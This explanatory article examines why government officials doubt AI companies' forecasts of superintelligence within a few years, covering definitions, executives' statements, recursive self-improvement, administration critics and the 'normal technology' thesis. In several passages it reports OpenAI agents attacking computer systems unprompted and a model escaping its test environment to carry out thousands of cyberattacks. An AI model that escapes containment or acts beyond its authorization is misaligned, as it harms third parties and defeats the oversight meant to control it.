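# Official skepticism toward AI companies' forecasts of superintelligence within two to five years

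## What AI companies have forecast and what the words mean

The heads of several large artificial intelligence (AI) companies expect AI to overtake people at nearly all intellectual work within a few years. The companies that come up most often in this debate are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), xAI (Grok), and Meta, which owns Facebook and builds its own models. If the forecasts are right, governments have very little time to write laws, hire people who can test these systems, or prepare for upheaval at work. Many officials are unconvinced. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), complained that many US policymakers seemed to see nothing to worry about, and that some denied AI posed any risk.

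"Officials" here means heads of government, ministers, legislators, agency staff, and the public scientific bodies that test AI, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A minister has to choose a policy, while a scientist at AISI has to report what a model did in a test and can decline to predict when superintelligence will arrive. The term excludes company executives and independent research groups such as RAND, a nonprofit that studies public policy, and METR, which measures what AI systems can do and reviews companies' safety claims.

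### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. There is no agreed test for it. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive. A useful timeline gives probabilities by date, such as a 20% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2035. Without a probability, "AGI by 2030" could mean that the forecaster is nearly certain or only has a hunch.

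Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of human AI researchers. If they do it well, they help build better AI systems, which then do the research even better. Company leaders call this loop recursive self-improvement (RSI). A takeoff is a period in which AI improves very quickly because AI is doing the research.

AGI causes the most trouble of all these terms. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists eight definitions in current use. One requires that AI be able to do most economically valuable work. Another scores models on ten mental abilities taken from human intelligence testing, and on this measure OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 27% and its successor GPT-5 scores 57%. A third, usually called "transformative AI", requires a change in society as large as the Industrial Revolution. A system could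 meet the first definition years before it met the third.

In a 2023 survey discussed by Sarma and colleagues, AI researchers' median estimate gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. For the "full automation of labor", the date was 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the second milestone requiring economic deployment as well as ability, but this is probably only part of the explanation. Jobs are made up of tasks, so a machine that outperformed people at every task should be able to do every job. It seems likely that the researchers understood the two phrases differently. Two ministers may therefore be given dates 69 years apart and both have an accurate account of expert opinion.

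Technologists and economists also disagree partly because they forecast different things. Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will first exist, perhaps inside a single company. Economists usually forecast its effects on wages and output, which come only after diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, public services and daily life. Sarma and colleagues point out that someone who predicts AGI by 2030 and someone who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 could both be right.

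In the United States, the word "superintelligence" has also recently become harder to use. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days, until late November, to draft a legal definition. In early December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still found uncertainty about what the term meant and how to use it. A federal document may now call an ordinary chatbot "super intelligence", so a US official who uses the phrase is not necessarily endorsing anybody's forecast.

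### What company leaders said in 2026

Amodei has made the most detailed forecast, about what he calls "powerful AI". It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It could use a computer the way a remote employee does and work alone for hours, days or weeks. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies at once, each perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Powerful AI is a much higher bar than AGI and comes close to superintelligence, so an official who remembers the forecast as "AGI in a couple of years" remembers a weaker claim than he made.

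In June 2026, Amodei restated the forecast in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and asked for binding safety tests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, written that September, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down, partly because a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke about the "singularity" on a podcast released on 6 December 2026. Sanders (2026) explains in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that the word refers to a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), had described in *An Alien Mind* the night in 2023 when early results from a new kind of model persuaded two of the company's researchers of what was coming.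 Giella reported a warning from Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang.

| Speaker | What would arrive | When | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January | Powerful AI | "as little as 1–2 years away", or "considerably further out" | "a decent chance" within 1–2 years, "a very strong chance" within the next few |
| Amodei, June | Powerful AI | If scaling laws continue "for only a year or two longer" | "likely", on that condition |
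| Amodei, September | A swarm of AI agents able to take over the internet | "in 6–12 months" | "could"; Amodei calls it a worry |
| Altman, December, in Sanders | The singularity | "on the eve" | No probability |
| Pachocki, September | Machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" | "in our lifetime" | A "sobering fact" |
| Wang, in Giella | Superintelligence | Soon, in Giella's paraphrase | No probability |

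None of these statements contains a percentage, and some commit the speaker to much more than others. Amodei's June version is the easiest to check because it has a definition, a condition and a period. If the scaling laws hold until the middle of 2028 and no such system exists, the forecast was wrong. Altman's has neither a date nor a threshold, and he had already made a similar claim in 2025, when he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence.

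Pachocki's words are consistent with superintelligence being several decades away. In *An Alien Mind*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the same essay as predicting recursive self-improvement within a few years, based on OpenAI's internal results. But that is a paraphrase, and recursive self-improvement is a different milestone from superintelligence.

Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that some leaders of frontier laboratories placed AGI one to four years away. They did not name the leaders, so the range can't be attributed to a particular company, such as Google DeepMind or xAI.

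Critics have used this vagueness as an argument against the forecasts. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that AGI has no clear definition and that its promoters project their promises into an undefined future, where hardly anyone can check them. This describes "on the eve of the singularity" rather well, but it fits Amodei's forecast less well because a claim about the next two years can be checked fairly soon.

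### Why they expect it so soon

The reasoning has two stages, and the first relies on a trend. Researchers have found that AI systems improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power and on more tasks, a pattern they call scaling laws. Better methods add to this improvement by getting the same performance from less computing. Amodei says that by June 2026 models wrote most of the code at the big AI companies, when four years earlier they could hardly produce one sensible line. If a trend like that continues, which he grants is not certain, AI should be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years.

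There are two obvious reasons to doubt this. First, the trend may not last. Sarma and colleagues list several things that might end it, including a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash and regulation. Second, progress on the skills that researchers have measured may not extend to "essentially everything". AI may stay "jagged", meaning superb at some kinds of work and poor at others, even if its average ability rises.

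The second stage is why the forecast timelines are so short. Once AI does a large share of AI research, the trend no longer depends on the number and speed of human researchers. In January Amodei thought that AI might be only one to two years from building its own successor without human help. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by September OpenAI was saying its agents did three days' work for every day its human researchers did.

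An invented example shows how much this stage could shorten the wait for superintelligence. Suppose human researchers working alone would need ten years to reach it. If AI doubles their pace and the pace then stays constant, the wait is five years. If the pace instead keeps doubling every year, the first year yields two years' worth of progress and the second yields four. The remaining four years' worth takes six months at eight times the original pace, so the whole wait is two and a half years.

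Two people can agree on how hard the remaining problems are and still disagree by years about the date, because they differ on how much AI speeds up research and whether the speed-up keeps growing. It may not keep growing, since experiments need chips and electricity as well as ideas, and a laboratory with a million automated researchers might spend much of its time waiting for computers. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson tried to model the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, including the cost of hardware. According to Sarma and colleagues, the model's result was that under a wide range of assumptions, AI might go from slightly speeding up research to fully replacing human researchers in a few years rather than decades.

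### Four separate claims

Arguments about these forecasts often mix four claims: that superintelligence is possible, that it is near, that it is dangerous, and that government should act. An official can accept or reject each claim separately, except that accepting the second requires accepting the first.

An official who thinks superintelligence is possible and dangerous but decades away may still want government to act now. Defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for early AGI in the same way. They add that AI could become dangerous in hacking or biological research well before it met any definition of AGI. Even an official who regards superintelligence as science fiction can therefore support testing today's models for these abilities without contradiction.

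An official may instead believe the forecast dates but doubt that superintelligence would be dangerous. Someone who expects it by 2029, and expects it mainly to bring medicines, growth and military strength, has good reason to pay for data centers and power stations and little reason to slow development.

Someone can also accept the first three claims but reject the fourth, because laws can backfire. They might hold back one country while its rivals carry on, or lead to regulatory capture, where the regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves, for instance by shutting out competitors. The US administration's position is close to this, though it has not endorsed the companies' dates. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that, on the day of the renaming order, the vice president spoke in favor of working with AI companies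 instead of regulating them. Giella quotes Trump as conceding that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful".

The word "act" can cover a wide range of government actions, including the accord in Robles's headline. At the mild end, a government encourages companies to let outside evaluators in. At the strong end, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) outlines legislation that includes compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Sanders reports that Altman now also wants limits on how far and how fast self-improvement may go. An official might support outside evaluation but oppose speed limits.

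Amodei's record shows that the forecast and the policy are only loosely connected. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic suspected that AI would reshape the world within a few years and that it might help someone make biological weapons, yet the company asked lawmakers for little more than transparency. Amodei explains that nobody knew what form the risks would take, and that early laws might have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. By June 2026, Amodei wanted mandatory testing by outsiders and a government power to block a model's release, mainly because of evidence of a specific danger, above all the hacking ability of an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview.

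## Officials who call the forecasts self-serving

On 9 August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5 and ten months before Amodei asked for mandatory testing, David Sacks wrote on X that fears of runaway AI were mistaken. Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor, was then President Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto. He argued in the post that the predictions had failed, but he didn't question anyone's motives. He and others in the administration argued only later that somebody was gaining from the predictions.

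### Sacks and Krishnan in August 2025

The full text is in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*, a blog post that endorsed it. The central argument has four steps:

1. The "doomers" predicted a takeoff. The leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a "godlike superintelligence".
2. If that were happening, one model would be pulling away from the rest.
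3. No model is pulling away. The leading models get similar scores on benchmarks (standard tests of AI), the companies keep overtaking one another, and the models are developing different strengths, such as coding or mathematics.
4. So the predictions were wrong.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, Sacks's parenthetical claim that leapfrogging "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off". If ability fit on a single scale and doubled every year, a company three months behind the leader would have about 84% of the leader's ability, which would look like clustering. If ability doubled every month, the follower would have only an eighth, and customers would notice. The clustering was therefore good evidence that no company's AI, or at least none that the public could use, was improving explosively in mid-2025.

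Sacks's evidence was much weaker as a guide to the years ahead. If every company's models doubled in ability each year, the companies would stay just as close together, but after five years all of their models would be 32 times as able. The forecasts also don't require a single winner. Amodei's "country of geniuses" could appear in three companies' data centers within a few months of one another, and Sacks's evidence would look the same until shortly before that happened.

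Sacks conceded that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", and that the market might yet shrink to a few companies once the investment boom ended. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* added that a company nobody has founded yet can overtake the early leaders, as Google did in internet search. Sacks refuted the claim that a takeoff was already under way, with one company winning outright, but not the forecast of superintelligence by 2030.

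Sacks called the overall situation "Goldilocks", and he had other reasons for liking it. He said that open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, offered 80–90% of the capability for 10–20% of the cost, and that startups could build specialized products on top of the big general models. He also said people were still in charge, because models were "at zero in terms of setting their own objective function". Someone had to give them context, prompt them heavily, check the output and repeat the process. He therefore concluded that predictions of mass job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself".

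Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, contrasted this with a survey by the employment consultants Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which showed a 140% jump in layoffs in July 2025, with nearly half of the layoffs connected to AI and "technological updates". One month of layoffs is weak evidence, especially because blaming AI makes an employer look better than blaming falling sales.

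The premise about human control has held up least well. *Trump Reveals If He’s Looking at AI Controls* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model got out of its test environment in July 2026 and carried out more than 17,000 cyberattacks. Sacks's sentence may still be true on a narrow reading, because picking targets is not quite the same as choosing an ultimate goal. But he used it to show that AI needs a person at every step, and that is no longer true.

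Sriram Krishnan, another White House official working on AI, went further than Sacks that August. He called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". His evidence was apparently GPT-5, which disappointed many people who had expected a leap. If "imminent" meant within a year, Krishnan had a point, since a company close to AGI would probably have had something more impressive to release. But GPT-5 was weak evidence against AGI over a longer period. It was a modest improvement on the models OpenAI had released a few months earlier, but a very large one on GPT-4, which was two years old. Nothing that happened in August 2025 could disprove Anthropic's forecast at the time, which was for late 2026 or 2027.

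### Two charges of self-interest

An official who calls the forecasts self-serving may mean that the companies are hyping AI to raise money, or that they are spreading fear to get favorable rules. People often confuse these two accusations.

The charge of hype is based on AI companies' need for funding. They spend enormous sums long before they earn them back, so they need investors who believe that something huge is coming soon, and a forecast of superintelligence in two years is what such investors want to hear. The charge applies to both the predicted date and the predicted capabilities. A Fortune (2025) article on the cooling of AGI talk that August offers some support for it. Observers were already arguing over whether the companies had toned down their language as a marketing move or because the market had changed. Market strategist Shay Boloor welcomed the shift because markets reward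 execution and not "vague 'someday superintelligence' narratives". The article also mentions a debate inside OpenAI about whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress might make it harder for the company to declare that it had achieved AGI. If so, OpenAI had an interest in how the term was used.

Some officials accuse companies of exaggerating the danger of superintelligence to bring about regulatory capture. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for the audits and lawyers that new rules might require, but a startup or a group of volunteers giving away an open-source model may not be able to. This accusation concerns the danger and the proposed remedy, so it can be correct even if the forecast is too. An executive might sincerely expect superintelligence in 2028 and also want a law that keeps competitors out.

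The two charges also require different evidence. An official would test for hype by comparing past forecasts with what happened, and for capture by reading the proposed law and asking who could afford to comply with it.

Sacks leaned toward the charge of fear from the start, but at first he only implied it. In the August post he wrote that the most likely AI dystopia was a marriage of corporate and state power, in which governments use "Trust & Safety" as a pretext for censorship. On that view, a safety regulator is part of the threat. By November 2025 he was accusing Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, by name. Fortune (2025) reports his claim that its money had bought a global public relations campaign warning of "Godlike" AI. As evidence, he cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United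 States.

The 44-point gap needs an explanation, but the poll doesn't show its cause. China and the United States differ in their news media, their recent economic growth and what people feel free to tell a pollster, as well as in how much Open Philanthropy spends in each country. Open Philanthropy is also a foundation that doesn't sell AI, so even if Sacks was right about the campaign, it would not explain why the heads of AI companies make the same forecasts to their own investors.

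### Trump's "hoax" posts

Trump's position changed during 2026. In May he was due to sign an order that people could have seen as government screening of commercial AI models, which Fortune (2026) described as a significant shift. He called off the signing hours before the ceremony. He told reporters, in remarks carried by the radio station AM 590 The Answer, that the United States was ahead of everybody and that he didn't want to do anything "to get in the way of that lead". In July, after the OpenAI model's cyberattacks, he told Mitchell's outlet, the Daily Signal, "We're looking at controls".

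By September, Trump's position had hardened. Early that month, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. When asked on 10 September whether he had any concerns about extinction, Trump replied, "No, I don't have any." Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, adds that Trump was worried instead about losing to China, which he thought was about a year behind the United States.

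That weekend, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Trump responded on Monday, 14 September, with a series of posts on Truth Social. He wrote that the idea of AI "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX" (The Daily News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' claims 'conspiracy' against AI, data centers*, 2026). The Next Web's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) reports that he compared the fears to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

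*Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026) quotes more of the posts, in which Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory powers over these companies". He accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". He also wrote that there was a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centers, and that only China was happy about it.

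Trump gave no evidence of a conspiracy, and his question about bankruptcy fits poorly with an allegation of self-interest. If strict rules would ruin the companies, the executives wouldn't get rich by asking for them. An official could reply that the executives expect the rules to be mild or to ruin somebody else, but Trump didn't say so. As he phrased it, the question suggests that the executives are irrational, or possibly sincere, more than greedy.

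His other argument was about the track record of people who predict catastrophe. On 21 September, in a post quoted by Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026), he wrote that the people warning about AI were the same people who had said global warming would kill everyone in twelve years. A failed forecast is a good reason to trust a forecaster less, but he did not show that Amodei, Altman or Elon Musk, the AI company leaders whose warnings he was answering, had made the climate prediction.

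Trump did not say in any of these posts that superintelligence was far away. In the 21 September post he predicted that AI would be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution, or the Internet, itself", which is roughly the bar for transformative AI, and added that whoever wins AI, wins. He promised to "only encourage AI or, SI (SUPER INTELLIGENCE)", while leaving it to the Department of Justice and other law enforcement bodies to "rein things in if we have to". He signed the order that renamed the technology eight days later.

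Of the four claims separated earlier, Trump rejected the danger outright, along with most of the case for new rules. He never addressed the date, and he described the size of the change much as the companies do. He is therefore not a good example of skepticism about timelines, even if he is an example of official skepticism about AI.

### Vance and Bessent

Vice President JD Vance came closest to openly accusing AI companies of seeking regulatory capture when he spoke to reporters on the same Monday as the hoax posts. He said he felt "a little bit weird" about so many AI companies "begging the government to regulate them", and that it seemed to him "a bit of a Trojan horse". IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026) notes that he did not name any company or explain what any of them hoped to gain.

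In the same conversation, Vance said that there were "obviously risks to AI", that the administration was concerned about them, and that it wanted to "regulate smartly" with the agreement of Congress. He had already told Air Force Academy graduates earlier in the year that humans must make life-and-death decisions, according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026). His position therefore differs noticeably from Trump's. He thinks the danger is real and is suspicious of the people who warn about it most loudly. The two also disagree about how regulation would affect the companies, since Trump expects it to bankrupt them and Vance suspects they would profit from it.

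Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a third complaint in an interview published on 3 October. "This alarmism without solutions by some of the AI community, that's not leadership," he said, and he argued that the people at the labs had to accept responsibility for the risks. When the interviewer brought up executives who were asking for regulation, Bessent answered, "Well, then they should slow down." *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) also quotes him as saying that "we cannot lose our lead to the Chinese".

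It is hard to satisfy both demands. A company that slows down alone loses ground to American rivals as well as Chinese ones. That is the usual reason for wanting a rule that binds everyone. But Bessent's complaint has some merit, because it is fair to ask an executive who says his product might kill everyone why he keeps building it.

Bessent can't have thought all the alarm was invented, because he had raised some himself. In April he and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of Wall Street's banks to an urgent meeting and warned them about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In October he worried that Chinese models were "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones but came without guardrails. A year earlier, Sacks had presented almost the same figures for open-source models as good news.

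| Official | Is it near? | Is it dangerous? | What should government do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks, August 2025 | No sign of a takeoff, though "this could change" | Mainly if state and corporate power combine | Keep competition strong |
| Krishnan, August 2025 | Imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong" | Called the idea of imminent AGI itself "harmful" | Not addressed |
| Trump, September 2026 | No date, but "bigger than the Industrial Revolution" | "HOAX" | Encourage it and use existing powers |
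| Vance, September 2026 | No date | "Obviously risks" | "Regulate smartly", with Congress |
| Bessent, October 2026 | No date | Yes, including rogue AI agents | Hold the labs responsible and keep the lead over China |

Only the two statements from 2025 dispute the timing. AI improved a great deal over the following year, and the administration's most senior skeptics argued instead about danger, motives and China. They may have changed their minds about the timing, or they may have found motives an easier subject. Trump, Vance and Bessent offered little argument that autumn that superintelligence won't arrive by 2030.

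### The split inside the administration

Behind the posts, officials were arguing. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reports that senior members of the administration had met almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails. Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026), summarizing The New York Times, describes a private debate about whether AI could destabilize the economy. Much of this reporting relies on unnamed sources, who usually take a side in the dispute they describe.

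The accounts broadly agree on how officials were divided. Bessent and Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, were open to some regulation, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the federal government not to interfere, according to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), which relays reporting by The Atlantic. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, adds that Wiles and Bessent had quietly encouraged the voluntary review of new models. In Curi's account, Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael were on the opposing side and feared that a slowdown or new rules would reduce competition among the leading companies, which is again the charge of regulatory capture.

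In a separate dispute, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut ties with Anthropic after it refused to drop safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Such disputes probably affect how much officials trust a company that forecasts superintelligence, though they have nothing to do with when it will arrive. Relations also changed quickly. On 2 September Lutnick said that Anthropic was "back on the right side" with the administration (Curi 2026, *Lutnick*), but twelve days later the president was mocking its chief executive.

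Departments were also competing for control. Commerce holds many of the legal powers over AI, including export controls and the center that tests models. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy has influence with the president but few powers of its own, and one source dismissed it as a shop of "thinkers". Curi (2026) reports in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* that the administration was still debating an AI regulator modeled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, which the government supervises. Sacks, by then an outside adviser, opposed it, arguing that "a thicket of laws" already applied to AI. A White House spokesperson called the account of a rift "fake news".

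In the autumn Trump asked a "super intelligence" task force to consider these disagreements and gave it 120 days, so its advice should arrive early in 2027. Scott Kupor, who is one of its chairs and runs the federal government's personnel office, gave the most careful argument against legislating now. He told Curi that the worst mistake would be to "assume a static set of knowledge" and write rules based on it that then had unintended consequences. Kupor and his colleagues would rather have outside auditors report directly to company boards. They think such reports would have serious consequences under securities law, presumably because a board that has read about a danger can't safely hide it from investors.

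Kupor concludes that rules for AI would soon be obsolete. His argument works only if AI is changing fast, because rules for a stalled technology would be easy to write. Amodei also sees AI changing rapidly, but he concludes that rules are urgent.

Agency staff have had less freedom to speak than the politicians, and their position has become more awkward. The Commerce Department's testing center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. Its scientists are among the few people in government who can compare a company's claims with a model's behavior. The president has called the danger a hoax, so if their findings pass through his White House, outsiders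 will find it harder to know what the scientists think.

The faction that favored oversight also lost its organizer, Wiles, who is no longer chief of staff. She had been the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*.

### Talking to China about a hoax

The administration's dealings with China are hard to reconcile with the posts. In September, the same month Trump called the danger a hoax, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Stan reports that they discussed rogue AI agents and the use of AI by terrorists or other groups for cyber or biological attacks. After Trump met President Xi Jinping later that month, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI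 tensions* (2026). In early October, American officials were still preparing their proposal for the warning system, which was meant to let both governments act before a problem spread.

In late September, Trump said he did not want an AI safety deal with China. But when he and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, he said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Both remarks are in *The AI arms race has a new front* by Catherine Thorbecke (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

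The administration could have done all this without accepting the companies' dates. A government might want a human in charge of its missiles, or a warning about a runaway hacking program, because of what AI can already do. Talks also require little commitment, and Trump may have wanted something agreeable to announce. The incident channel is harder to dismiss. Rogue agents were on the agenda in New York, and a government certain that AI could never escape human control would not need to be warned that it had escaped.

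## Officials who expect powerful AI to change economies slowly

An official can accept much of what the companies forecast about AI's abilities and still expect the economy of 2035 to look similar to today's. On this view, even a capable model would change the economy slowly, because firms have to reorganize their work around it, regulators have to approve what it designs, and people have to build things in the physical world. For example, a drug designed by a very capable model may still need a trial that follows patients for two years.

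The officials closest to this position are economists who forecast budgets or study productivity, and they mostly express it in numbers. The position doesn't depend on AI progress being disappointing, unlike Krishnan's claim that GPT-5 had disproved imminent AGI, and it doesn't involve accusing anyone of lying.

### The argument of "AI as Normal Technology"

Two computer scientists outside government, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, have made the fullest case that AI will change economies slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also count as normal technologies. By September 2025 they had given their newsletter the same name and published a guide there that restated the thesis and answered critics.

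They start from the theory of how innovations spread and divide the process into four stages. The examples below come from slides Narayanan presented at the World Bank.

| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of a method or capability | Large language models | Unsolved research problems |
| Innovation, meaning useful products | An AI code editor | Making a model dependable enough to sell |
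| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | The time people need to learn |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Changes to organizations and laws |

A breakthrough speeds up the first stage but may do little for the other three. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it. Since deployment takes a long time, governments and firms get many chances to shape the result. They also argue that many limits on AI's power come from institutions, laws and the physical world, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. If that is right, even AI that improves itself would change society gradually. In fields where mistakes can kill, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to trail capability by decades.

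Suppose a building permit takes 100 days, ten of which an engineer spends writing documents. An AI that writes the documents instantly cuts the wait to 90 days, and a superintelligent AI can't cut it further unless somebody changes how the permit office works. The guide gives air traffic control as a real example of this kind of delay, because it still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor add that faster work doesn't always produce more value. If the lawyers on both sides of a case can write twice as much, they may only create more paperwork for each other.

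Reliability matters for the second stage. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a later paper by Narayanan, Kapoor and others that proposes measuring an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. Two agents might each get 90% of jobs right. If one always fails on the same kind of job, a firm can give those jobs to people. If the other fails at random, somebody has to check everything it does, and the firm saves much less.

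Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favor policies that build resilience, the ability to absorb unforeseen harms and recover from them. They prefer this to relying on predictions or trying to prevent all harm. A reviewer in the online journal Jotwell points out that their argument still leaves room for regulation, including laws on misinformation, deepfakes and lost jobs.

*AI as Normal Technology* goes further than many economists would, because it also calls superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized." But it describes its economic and safety arguments as largely separate, so a finance ministry can adopt the economic arguments without the safety ones.

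### Their replies, and where the argument is weak

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research quickly produces superintelligence, wrote a long response. He thought recursive self-improvement was the heart of the disagreement and was surprised that the essay hardly mentioned it. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the guide that the outside bottlenecks would remain however much AI improved its own design. Separately, they thought in September 2025 that the field was nowhere close to such a loop. Yet they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. It should make little difference if the outside bottlenecks are as strong as Narayanan and Kapoor say, so they seem unsure that the bottlenecks are that strong.

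Other critics point out that people are adopting AI faster than any earlier technology, often showing a chart of ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people can have access to AI without changing how they work. A year later, ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million users. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users opened one on a given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Those figures were good evidence against the chart, but they are now old for this subject.

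The thesis is also hard to test. Its authors say that because it concerns AI's effects and not its abilities, a disappointing model shouldn't make anyone more sympathetic to it and a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone less so. They also decline to describe what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045. Their position is consistent, but it means that only fast effects on the economy could prove the thesis wrong, and by the time officials saw those effects, it would be late to prepare.

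*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's impact may be gradual at first but says it doesn't follow that AI is normal. One reason to agree is that AI could help reorganize work, whereas people had to redesign factories for electricity themselves, which took decades. Amodei's "powerful AI" could use a computer as a remote employee does, so it could take over many desk jobs with little reorganization and plan much of the reorganization that remained. It would help less with a two-year drug trial. Slow change is therefore more likely in hospitals and construction than in software or finance.

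The claim that harm comes with deployment has held up less well, because the OpenAI model that escaped from its test environment in July 2026 attacked other computers before anyone had adopted it. Slow adoption protects society from harms that require millions of users, such as mass unemployment, but a single system can break into other computers without having any users.

### Cole Donovan's comparison with fusion

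Cole Donovan is a different sort of skeptic. Donovan was an assistant director at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, covering international science and technology as well as research security and infrastructure, and has since become director of policy and advocacy at the Stand Up for Science Foundation. In *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, Donovan (2025) writes as a longtime supporter of fusion energy who recognizes the sales pitch that a revolution is near and utopia is one round of investment away.

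Donovan argues that such promises harm the work itself. Promoters of fusion have often claimed that the next stage could go ahead without solving the hardest problems. Money then goes to projects that promise quick results, and the difficult engineering loses funds and people until the boom ends. Donovan thinks superintelligence is in a worse position than fusion, because fusion researchers know they need a reactor that produces more energy than it consumes, while nobody has agreed how to measure a superintelligence.

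The comparison with fusion fits AI companies' promises better than their technology. AI companies have products and fast-growing revenue, while fusion companies have no power stations from which to sell electricity. Donovan also dismissed the models as "fancy predictive text" that was bad at math, a judgment that was soon outdated. By the following summer, economists at the Federal Reserve were citing AI's resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as an example of AI speeding up research.

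Two of Donovan's other points don't depend on how good the models are. The first, which applies the bottleneck argument to science, is that even a superintelligence would need new observations of the world, and somebody has to pay for the telescopes, laboratories and monitoring stations needed to make them. The second is that if a government cuts climate monitoring or education because it expects AI to solve those problems soon, and the AI comes late, the money and expertise will already be gone. An official who thinks superintelligence by 2030 is fairly likely might still see that risk as a good reason to keep funding the weather service.

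### What official forecasts assume about AI

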